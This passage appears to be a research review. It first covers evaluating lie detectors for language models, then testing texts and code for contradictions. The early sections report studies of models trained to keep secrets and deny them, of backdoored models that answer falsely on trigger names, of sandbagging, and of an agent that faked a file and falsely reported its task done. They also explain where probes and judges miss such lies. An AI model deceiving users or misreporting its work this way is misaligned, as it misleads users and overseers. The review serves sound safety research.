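Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score is enough alone, because δ can also reflect a lack of ability and ρ can reflect a systematic mistake. They rely on the two scores together, but the shortcut produces both. One of their experiments also counts against reading δ as a measure of lying. They gave two models an incentive to say yes by telling them that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed. This moved ρ towards invented links but barely changed δ, which should have risen if it measured statements the models knew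 to be false.

A simpler method is to ask the model what it believes. Asad and colleagues had models rate each of their own answers on two ten-level scales, one for how likely the answer was to be true (belief) and one for how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment). In one prompt, the model plays a salesperson who has to sell a counterfeit luxury product. Another language model read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer and judged whether the response was deceptive, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators.

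The most informative results come from prompts that created a conflict of interest without requesting a false answer. The table gives the AUROC for detecting deceptive responses from a low rating, on two benchmarks:

| Model | Belief, DeceptionBench | Belief, MASK | Commitment, DeceptionBench | Commitment, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
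| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The figures for GPT-OSS-20B are based on fewer than 30 deceptive responses per benchmark. Belief works better than commitment in every case, which matters because commitment is closer to what a reader notices. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive responses to the same prompt, annotators said they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher commitment rating.

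The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.99 for instructed lies, but a score that detected only which prompt the model had received would do nearly as well. The figure pools responses to prompts that asked for false answers with responses to honest prompts, which did not. In the scenarios it covers, the judge found deception in 64% to 100% of responses to the prompts that asked for false answers and in at most 1% of responses to the honest prompts.

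An instruction to lie does not fully explain the low belief ratings. When the researchers showed Qwen and GLM their own answers in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions, the models still gave the deceptive answers they had produced without being told to lie an average belief rating of 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the others. When Qwen had to express maximum certainty in its false answers on one set of scenarios, its average commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85 while its belief stayed below 0.08.

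These models misled the user and then admitted it in their ratings, and the method depends on that admission. They were told to express certainty, which meant giving the highest rating they could justify. This is a weaker instruction than telling them to hide the lie from the person collecting the ratings. A model trying to hide the lie could rate its false answer as true.

The method can also fail without any such effort. Asad and colleagues tested models with a backdoor, meaning models trained to behave differently when a harmless-looking trigger appeared. These models answered yes-or-no questions correctly until a message contained a trigger, such as a female name or an informal greeting, and then gave the wrong answer. In six combinations of model and trigger that worked as intended, the false answers received an average belief of 0.45 to 0.87. The AUROC for separating false answers from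 true ones by belief was only 0.53 for Qwen2.5-72B with the name trigger, and ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 for the other five combinations.

It is unclear whether this counts as a failure to detect lies. The reasoning that accompanied the false answers usually presented them as correct, and the judge found deception in only 11% to 25% of them. The training may have changed these models' beliefs when the trigger appears. If so, the false answers were mistakes rather than lies, and the belief rating was accurate.

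### How detectors fare on unfamiliar lies

An older method assumes that lying affects what the model says next. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi and colleagues asked unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and trained a simple classifier on the answers. According to Cooney and colleagues, the classifier detected goal-directed lies with an AUROC of 0.76 and seemed promising on kinds of lie absent from its training data.

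Cooney and colleagues tested this method much more widely, alongside three others. Two were probes on a model's internal activations. The Apollo probe is applied to the suspect answer, and the Did-You-Lie probe to the model's yes-or-no reply when asked whether it has just lied. The third was a separate language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the suspect model's reasoning and answer and judged whether that model had lied.

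The first experiment tested four detectors on lies that a prompt had requested. It used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, and added one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lying. Across 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

They then trained 13 models to keep a secret. One had to behave as if it knew that the user was female. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. When asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information, although it had written in its reasoning that it knew and should deny it. An agreement score would provide little evidence of this deception, since a model with no such secret would answer in much the same words.

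The detectors that used activations or token probabilities did far worse on these models than on prompted lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

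Part of the Apollo probe's problem was its threshold. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, no longer separated the two groups. Training doesn't explain the whole drop, because the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did poorly when the researchers used prompts to give ordinary models the secret about the user's gender. Only the Did-You-Lie probe kept its accuracy in that test, at 0.85, so its failure on the trained models is easier to attribute to the training.

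The judge that read the reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score overstates the judge's ability, because Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples and tests in which the model's belief was visible in the reasoning, which the judge could read. They did this to be sure that the models held the beliefs they denied. A model that didn't write down its plans would be harder to catch.

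Cooney and colleagues report that activation probes and the unrelated-question method had already shown near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings of Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained lies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. But Cooney and colleagues also examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or keep secrets, and found limited evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. If a test detects no lie in one of these models, the reason may be that the model wasn't lying.

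In work published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins and colleagues tried using wider training data. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, which included denying facts, pretending to lack an ability, agreeing with a user's mistake, and giving a false account of how the model had reached an answer. They then fine-tuned models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie.

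On kinds of lie that were in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than without fine-tuning. Sandbagging was almost impossible to detect after training on other lies. Detectors transferred best between superficially similar settings. For example, training on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped detect deliberately bad chess play, perhaps because both involve pretending to be unable to do something.

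A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning when asked whether the transcript contained a lie. That is much better than any agreement score in the sampling studies, even on honest errors. However, some of the transcripts make the task easy because they include the instruction to lie. Models also judged more accurately when asked about "the AI" in a transcript than when asked about themselves. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, and that models sometimes cannot identify why they gave an answer.

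### Why a high AUROC can still miss most lies

Lies are sometimes easier to establish when a model acts as an agent, because its actions are recorded. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music applications, and added pressure, such as a notice from a superior or a broken file. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One model told the user, while another created a text file with the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. An automated judge compared each report with the record of the agent's actions and found deception in 0% to 25% of runs, depending on the model.

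The researchers then trained probes to detect these cases. The probe for outright false statements had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs that contained such a statement and 295 that did not. But at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of harmless turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At a 2% false alarm rate it caught 57%, and at 5% it caught all of them.

These numbers are compatible because the AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a strict limit on false alarms depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. For example, seven of the 295 other runs could score higher than 30 of the 37 deceptive runs but lower than the remaining 7, while the other 288 score lower than every deceptive run. Only 30 × 7 = 210 of the 37 × 295 = 10,915 pairs of a deceptive run and another run would then be in the wrong order, for an AUROC of 0.98. But a threshold high enough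 to exclude those seven runs would catch only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs, or 18.9%.

Zhang and colleagues count false positives per turn, and a run in their benchmark averages 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of harmless runs of that length, and a rate of 5% would flag 56%. False alarms probably cluster in a few runs, which would make the share lower. Anyone who plans to use such a detector needs the false positive rate for the unit a person will review, such as a turn or a whole run.

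The transcripts used to train this probe came from Gemini models, whose activations are not public, so the researchers replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. The probe therefore detects something closer to a reader's reaction to a misleading report than to the writer's knowledge that it is false, and it does not show what happens inside the deceiving model.

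### Why labelled examples are hard to obtain

All of these figures depend on correctly sorting the examples into lies and honest statements. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have suitable examples of strategic deception.

It can be difficult to tell strategic deception from habit. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent concludes, whereas a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may do so because whining has worked before. If the dog keeps whining when its owner looks plainly sceptical, it is probably not reasoning about what the owner believes. A model that gives wrong answers whenever a certain name appears in its input is more like the dog. Detecting such a habit might require quite different signals from detecting strategic deception, so a method that detects one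 won't necessarily detect the other.

Role-play also makes it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding a facility that has had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply begins "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and then assures the President that all is well. This would count as dishonest under MASK, but the stage directions suggest that Gemini treated the prompt as a request for fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often answered that an AI researcher had. Asad and colleagues and Hopkins and colleagues both use MASK prompts, so the same doubt applies to part of their results.

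A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. After most MASK prompts, though, Gemini nearly always gave its real identity once told to stop role-playing. A researcher who recorded Gemini's usual answer as its belief would mark "I am Qwen" as a lie, even though Gemini may have believed it.

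Hopkins and colleagues had a similar problem in practice. About a quarter of their labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. Some of the apparent lies were probably due to chance. A hint about the user's opinion can make a model change its answer at random, in either direction, but a rule that compares answers before and after the hint will count every change towards the user's opinion as dishonest flattery. Ordinary sampling variation can therefore create false examples of lying in the data researchers use to test lie detectors.

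One response is to ignore whether the model intends to deceive and look only for statements it knows to be false. Smith and colleagues agree that this would make examples easier to collect, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether false statements in fiction count. A detector of such statements would also miss a model that misleads with true statements, unless follow-up questions forced the model to say something false.

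Another response is to label a case as deception only when the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. This gives clear labels for current models, but it counts any deception without a stated plan as honest, so a detector that only recognises talk of deceiving will appear to work very well. Smith and colleagues expect the problem to grow if future models can plan more without writing anything down.

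### What a test for deception needs

A test for deception needs evidence, separate from the answer, of what the model believed when it answered. This evidence can be a reply to a neutral question, a choice in another task (such as a verb ending in a French translation), or a record of what an agent had seen. Using more than one kind is better, because a prompt that changes the answer may also have changed the belief.

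Agreement among sampled answers to neutral questions is a sign that the model holds a belief it could lie about. The MASK benchmark requires this consistency before it records a belief. Smith and colleagues also recommend checking that answers stay consistent when the questions are rephrased.

To show that an answer is deceptive and not just false, the test must also connect it to a goal, usually by changing the goal while keeping the facts the same. If the drug company's manager wanted customers to hear about a supplier's mistake, a model serving the manager would cite that mistake instead of the packaging defect, while a model that had misread the file would have no reason to change its answer. Changing what the audience already knows is a further check, for the same reason that it helps to let the dog see a sceptical owner.

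The harmless cases matter as much as the lies. They should include honest mistakes, honest guesses and stories that everyone involved understands as fiction. Their prompts should be as similar as possible to those that produced the lies, so that a detector can't succeed by recognising the prompt. Some of the lies should be of kinds absent from the detector's training data, and some should come from models that learned to lie during training. The researcher should set the threshold in advance and report how many lies the detector catches at a false positive rate acceptable to a reviewer.

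An experiment on agreement scores could meet most of these conditions at modest cost. It would start with questions that a model answers correctly and consistently in a neutral setting. Some prompts would then give the model a reason to tell one particular lie, and others a reason to say anything other than the truth. The researcher would sample ten separate answers to each prompt and compare their spread with that of honest answers of similar length. If the particular lies were as consistent as the honest answers, and only the open-ended lies varied more, an agreement score could detect lies that a model made up anew for each answer but not a lie that it repeated across answers.

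## What a valid test for contradiction requires

Two answers contradict each other because of particular statements in them, so a test for contradiction has to find those statements and compare them. Suppose a language model writes two short biographies of an imaginary engineer:

- Answer 1: "Ruth Haller was born in Basel in 1931. She was 30 when her first bridge opened. At the time she lived in Zurich."
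- Answer 2: "The engineer Ruth Haller was born in 1934. Her first bridge opened in 1970. In retirement she lived in Basel."

The answers contain two conflicts. One is between the birth years, and the other appears only when three of the statements are read together. Finding both without wrongly flagging the two homes as a conflict takes five steps: splitting the answers into claims, restoring each claim's context, matching claims about the same thing, judging each matched pair, and checking the whole set.

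### Splitting the answers and restoring context

The first step splits "Ruth Haller was born in Basel in 1931" into two claims, one about the place and one about the year. Without this step, a judge may detect that two long answers conflict but be unable to find where. Splitting "She was 30 when her first bridge opened" into "She was 30" and "Her first bridge opened" goes too far, because it loses the connection between her age and the opening.

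Next, each claim has to make sense by itself, with names in place of pronouns and its time and conditions stated. "At the time she lived in Zurich" becomes "Ruth Haller lived in Zurich when her first bridge opened." A test that skips this step compares "She lived in Zurich" with "She lived in Basel" and reports a contradiction even when the sentences refer to different people or different times.

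Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) describe errors of this kind in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. All the systems they tested often confused people or things with the same name. Their own system, CLAIRE, also flagged facts from different periods as contradictory when the dates had been dropped from the claims, and it sometimes mistook rounding for disagreement. It could also treat "Alice believes Earth is flat" as conflicting with "Bob believes Earth is round", though both can be true.

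The conditions under which a text applies matter most when the texts are rules. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for conflicts among an organisation's policies. It counts two rules as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no course of action satisfies both. A leave rule for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff don't conflict, because they never apply to the same employee. A clause such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchases, so CLASH has a language model write a sentence of context for every clause before comparing them.

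### Matching claims about the same thing

Two biographies with 30 claims each form 900 pairs, but most claims have at most one counterpart in the other text, so only about 30 pairs are worth judging. Judging all 900 takes more computation than necessary and adds false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs would produce about nine false alarms in 900 pairs and usually none in 30.

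Embeddings suit this step because two claims on the same subject get nearby vectors even if they differ in a detail such as a birth year. The same property is a weakness in a test for contradiction. In one of the collections that Sami and colleagues used, 1,755 clauses from a local government's staff policies form about 1.5 million pairs. CLASH embeds each clause together with its sentence of context and keeps the 25 best matches for each, which leaves about 31,000 pairs, or 2%.

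The researchers planted contradictions in both collections and checked how often the contradicting clause was among the 20 nearest. Adding context raised this share from 74% to 98% for the university's regulations, but only from 80% to 81% for the local government collection. Another technique raised the local government figure to 88%. For each clause, a language model writes an imaginary clause that would contradict it, and the search favours real clauses that resemble both the original and the imaginary one.

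When the model that wrote the text is still available, a tester can ask it for the counterpart instead of searching for one. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) take a sentence such as "He was born on August 15, 1955", reduce it to "He; was born; _", and ask the model for a new sentence that fills the gap. In their example, about the computer vision researcher William T. Freeman, ChatGPT's second sentence gave the year as 1960. The prompt has to fix the subject but leave the answer open. Asking the model to rephrase the original or to continue the text worked less well, because the first constrained it too much and the second too little.

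### Judging each pair

In the fourth step, a model reads the two claims together and decides whether both can be true. It should also see the text around them, because a general rule often has its exception in the next sentence. Sami and colleagues gave the candidate pairs to GPT-5.1, first alone and then with five clauses of surrounding text on either side of each clause. They also tried a standard NLI model:

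| Collection | Judge | Planted contradictions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | NLI model | 62 of 100 | 41 |
| Local government | GPT-5.1, pair alone | 81 of 100 | 29 |
| Local government | GPT-5.1, with surrounding text | 76 of 100 | 5 |
| University | NLI model | 38 of 50 | 74 |
| University | GPT-5.1, pair alone | 43 of 50 | 29 |
| University | GPT-5.1, with surrounding text | 43 of 50 | 6 |

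Giving GPT-5.1 the surrounding text removed about four-fifths of its false alarms but made it miss a few real contradictions. The surrounding text mattered even more for Phi-4, a smaller language model, which labeled every candidate pair a contradiction without it. The weak NLI results fit the earlier finding that such models also miss plausible false answers. Reading both texts is therefore necessary but does not guarantee a good judgment.

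The false alarm counts are probably too low for ordinary documents. Sami and colleagues wrote the contradictions themselves, and their count excludes most flagged pairs that combined a planted clause with an unrelated real one. But CLASH also found five real contradictions that nobody had planted, which were confirmed after four language models voted on the candidates and the researchers checked the remaining ones by hand. In one, two policies at the same university require different forms for the same discrimination report.

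### Checking the whole set

The statements that Haller was 30 when her first bridge opened and that it opened in 1970 are compatible with each other, and each alone is compatible with a birth year of 1931 or 1934. Together they imply that she was born in 1939 or 1940, which rules out both 1931 and 1934. This is a joint inconsistency, like the one in the valve and alarm example, and a test that compares only pairs of statements will miss it. If an editor settles the dispute over her birth year by choosing one of those years, the biography will still be inconsistent.

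Song and colleagues trained a model for this last step. Their Set-Consistency Energy Network joins all the statements into one text, in random order, and a small language model called RoBERTa reads it and outputs a single number, the energy. Training aims to give consistent sets lower energy than inconsistent ones by reducing this loss:

loss = max(0, E(consistent set) − E(inconsistent set) + α)

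With α = 1, a consistent set with energy 0.2 and an inconsistent set with energy 0.5 give a loss of 0.7. The loss reaches 0 once the inconsistent set's energy is higher by at least 1. Training uses eight kinds of comparison, some of them between merged sets. For example, an inconsistent set should have higher energy alone than when merged with a consistent one, and two merged inconsistent sets should have higher energy than one. Song and colleagues then choose an energy threshold on separate data and classify every set above it as inconsistent.

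They tested it on sets of question-answer pairs, such as several answers about the colour of a desk, and on sets of sentences linked by logical words such as "if" and "or". The table gives the macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the consistent and inconsistent sets and is 1 for perfect classification:

| Method | Question-answer sets | Sentence sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pair by pair | 0.57 | 0.49 |
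| GPT-4o, whole set at once | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Energy network trained on both, pair by pair | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Energy network trained on both, whole set | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Energy network trained on question-answer sets only, whole set | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Energy network trained on sentence sets only, whole set | 0.51 | 0.98 |

Judging whole sets worked much better than judging pairs, but joint inconsistency, where statements conflict only when taken together, explains just part of the difference. Every inconsistent question-answer set contains two answers that contradict each other, so a perfect pairwise judge would have found them all. The pairwise methods did badly on these sets mainly because one false positive among many pairs is enough to label a consistent set inconsistent.

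An ordinary classifier trained on whole sets did about as well as the energy network, at 0.91 and 0.97. The energy network had a clearer advantage in identifying which statements caused the conflict. It picked out exactly the right ones in 92% of cases, compared with 78% for the classifier and 73% for GPT-4o.

On the kind of set it hadn't trained on (the last two rows of the table), the network did little better than a rule that gives every set the same label, which can score up to 0.42. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of the new kind raised the scores to 0.73 for sentence sets and 0.91 for question-answer sets. Results on real output were also modest. When GPT-4o answered related questions separately, such as whether carbon dioxide increases or decreases the number of polar bears, the network classified 69% of the answer sets correctly, compared with 60% for GPT-4o itself. The network missed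 45% of the inconsistent sets.

Newer language models are much better at noticing joint conflicts without special training. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models received descriptions of where imaginary places lay relative to one another. The descriptions could not all be true, and the models could either infer the relation between two places or point out the contradiction. GPT-4o pointed it out in 15% of 380 cases, o1-mini in 91% and o4-mini in 99%. Every case contained a contradiction, so the figures don't measure how often these models would report one where none exists.

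It is easier to detect that a set of claims is inconsistent than to find which claims conflict. To find them, He et al. use a language model as a judge and narrow down the set. If the judge finds the whole set inconsistent, the method splits it in half and checks each half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from each, so the method keeps one half fixed while it removes claims from the other, then does the reverse. The number of checks grows with the number of conflicting claims, but only slowly with the size of the set.

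They compared this search with asking a model to return the largest consistent subset in one step. On sets of about 28 claims built from VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the claims it should have kept when it worked in one step, and 96% when it used the search. On sets built from another fact-checking collection, however, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 98% in one step and 96% with the search. The VitaminC result is also weak evidence about joint inconsistency, because each planted conflict in those sets was between just two claims.

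### Local pieces that have to fit together

Sheaf theory is a branch of mathematics that deals with how local information combines into a whole. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) proposes using the theory, which it compares to cutting several copies of a picture into different pieces, to check collections of texts such as laws for inconsistencies. Pieces from different copies can be glued together into the original picture if they match wherever they overlap. In a drawing of an impossible triangle, each corner looks like a possible object, but the corners can't be joined into a solid object.

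One of their examples consists of three claims about the earth. Each claim allows certain combinations of facts:

| Claim | What it allows |
|---|---|
| "The earth is flat" | Flat, with a sky of any colour |
| "The earth has a blue sky" | Any shape, with a blue sky |
| "Flat planets have red skies" | Flat with a red sky, or not flat with a sky of any colour |

The third claim overlaps with the first on the earth's shape and with the second on the colour of its sky. It is consistent with the first only if the earth is flat and has a red sky, and with the second only if the earth isn't flat. The third claim is therefore consistent with each of the others separately, but all three can't be true together.

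Huntsman and colleagues suggest that language models could supply the local judgments. They asked two versions of ChatGPT to rate the consistency of each pair of claims from 0 to 10, a hundred times per pair. Both sometimes gave a low rating to "Flat planets have red skies" and "The earth is flat", and the researchers take this as a sign that the method can detect the hidden conflict. The evidence is weak, because those two claims are compatible. The models may have rated them low because the real sky is blue. If the claims were about an invented planet, a correct judge would rate all three pairs 10.

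Rating pairs of claims is therefore not enough. The method needs a record of what each claim allows, like the right-hand column of the table, and a language model would have to extract it reliably from ordinary prose. Huntsman and colleagues outline the gluing step but do not test it on real documents. They acknowledge that the order in which claims arrive could affect the result and that the process could take a lot of computation.

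Exact matching would also be too strict for real texts. Dietz and Robinson (2026), in *Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures*, a chapter on modelling conscious experience, describe a graded measure called the consistency radius. In their main example, the images from the two eyes should agree where the eyes' fields of view overlap, and the radius measures how far the images are from fitting a single scene. A statistical test then estimates whether one scene could have produced a mismatch that large. *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar measure to check whether versions of a scientific model fitted under different conditions agree where those conditions overlap.

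A test for contradiction has to determine whether a writer meant a figure to be exact. "About 1930" doesn't contradict 1931, and a test could allow for this by tolerating small differences between dates. But 23% of the Wikipedia contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected were between numbers that differed by one, often years, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding would miss them.

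### Program code, where disagreement has an exact meaning

Code avoids most of these difficulties because a computer can run it. If two programs for the same task return different results for the same input, and the task has only one correct result, at least one program is wrong. No model has to judge what the programs mean. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on such disagreements.

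They define a language model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two programs it writes independently will give different results for a random input. Its error is the probability that one such program gives the wrong result. Whenever two programs differ, either the first is wrong or the second is, so the probability of a difference can't exceed the sum of their two error probabilities:

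incoherence ≤ 2 × error

If pairs of programs disagree on 12% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 6%. Any disagreement proves that the model sometimes writes faulty code for that task. Low embedding similarity doesn't prove that either answer is wrong, since two correct answers can have different embeddings.

The researchers had 16 language models write ten programs for each of 590 Python tasks from two collections, MBPP and HumanEval, and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task. They used reference solutions only to measure the true error:

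| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with some error where programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Average error over all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Average error where no programs disagreed | 19% | 5% |

The last row shows that the test misses errors that all the programs share. If a task asks for the median of a list and all ten programs compute the mean, they never disagree and are nearly always wrong. Programs that agreed were less likely to be wrong, but on MBPP their average error was still almost two-thirds of the overall average.

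Sampling more programs, or more varied ones, exposed more errors. When GPT-4o wrote 50 programs per task instead of ten, the share of faulty tasks detected rose from 72% to 81% on MBPP and from 70% to 82% on HumanEval, with about five times the computation. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share from 54% to 81% on MBPP with almost no extra computation. Neither change can expose an error that every program shares.

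The guarantee also depends on the task. The published version of the study, *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026), states the assumption that correct programs always return the same result for the same input. If a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to ten, two correct programs can return different pairs. Ambiguous task descriptions cause the same problem, as do open-ended requests in ordinary language, such as "Name a French river."

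### How to validate a test

The examples used to evaluate a test should make it impossible to succeed by measuring topic or wording. For the claim "Haller was born in Basel in 1931", a fair set would include all six kinds of comparison:

| Relation to the claim | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | "Haller was born in 1931 in Basel" | "Basel was the engineer's birthplace" |
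| Neutral | "Haller's sister was born in Basel in 1934" | "Her parents ran a bakery" |
| Contradicts | "Haller was born in Basel in 1934" | "She came into the world in Geneva" |

Word overlap should be about equal within each column. The sentence about the sister is especially useful because a detector that reacts to any changed number will flag it. In tests of whole sets, each impossible set should likewise be paired with a consistent set that differs in one claim. For example, it can't all be true that Haller was born in 1931, that her first bridge opened in 1970, and that she was 30 when it opened, but changing the opening year to 1961 makes the claims consistent.

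People should label the pairs, preferably several people per pair, and they should see the surrounding text. They won't always agree. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) uses a collection with about a hundred labels per pair. In one case, 70 annotators labelled "The National Football League semifinals are set" and "They were unable to disclose when the dates would be set" a contradiction. Reporting results separately for unanimous and disputed pairs would show whether a detector fails on clear cases or only where people also disagree.

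Some of the contradictions should come from real texts. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations, in which 87% of the conflicts were artificial. Real contradictions take a lot of work to find, and showing that nothing contradicts a claim is even harder. In the Wikipedia study, annotators read 21 passages on average before labelling a fact consistent, and they could still have missed a contradiction elsewhere in the encyclopedia.

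Another control, like the query-free one for MOLDCAST, hides one of the two texts to check that the detector isn't just responding to the style of the other. *Math Natural Language Inference* replaced the first sentence of all 279 pairs with a true dummy statement, "Right adjoints preserve limits". Four recent language models then correctly labelled nearly all the pairs neutral.

The test also needs material from subjects and writers absent from its training data, because the energy network's scores fell sharply on a new kind of set. The researcher should fix the threshold before looking at this material. CLAIRE's accuracy was 76.5% on the half of the data that Semnani and colleagues used to set its threshold, and 69.3% on the other half. The second half's larger share of contradictions may explain part of the drop.

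The results should measure the whole procedure, because a contradiction discarded at an early step never reaches the judge. When GPT-5.1 judged passages with their surrounding text, the procedure missed 24 of the 100 contradictions planted in the local government's policies. CLASH discarded eight before they reached GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 rejected the other 16.

### How many flags are right

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 matched pairs are contradictions, and that a test catches 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless pairs:

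| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless pairs | 9,900 | 990 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,080 |

Suppose a test catches 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless pairs. If 100 of 10,000 pairs are contradictions, the test flags 1,080 pairs, and only 90 of those flags, about 8%, are right. In an evaluation with equal numbers of contradictions and harmless pairs, 90% of the same test's flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right when contradictions make up 1% of pairs, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

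A second check of the flagged pairs can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its errors were independent, 81 contradictions and 99 harmless pairs would remain, and 45% of the flags would be correct. Two models often misjudge the same ambiguous sentence, so the real gain would be smaller.

The share of contradictions varies between kinds of text, and this affects how many of a test's flags are right. Semnani and colleagues sampled 700 facts from Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23, or 52% of the flags. They estimate that at least 3.3% (±1.7 percentage points) of Wikipedia's facts contradict something else in it. Mündler and colleagues found contradictions for 17.7% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in 2023. At that rate, about 66% of the flags from the test in the table would be right. Anyone using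 a test should therefore label a random sample of their own material before trusting its flags.

The choice of pairs to test matters just as much. Running a test with a 10% false positive rate on all 1.5 million pairs in the local government's policies would wrongly flag about 150,000 of them.

### Which claim is false, and why

A perfect test for contradiction would prove that 1931 and 1934 can't both be Ruth Haller's birth year, but it couldn't determine when she was born. Both years could be wrong. In 63.1% of the contradictions that Mündler and colleagues found in ChatGPT's text, neither sentence was true.

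Removing claims until the rest are consistent doesn't show which claims are true either. In Haller's case, deleting both birth years would remove the contradiction, and so would deleting one birth year and the date of the bridge. He et al. warn that such repairs can remove a true claim that only a minority of sources support. Finding the true date requires an outside record, such as a birth certificate, which is often unavailable. Mündler et al. could not verify 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using text from the web.

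A test for contradiction can't tell a lie from a mistake, because both can produce the same two sentences. A model might give two birth years for Haller because it was guessing, because its training data contained both, or because it had confused Haller with someone else. It might also have been lying and failed to keep its answers consistent.
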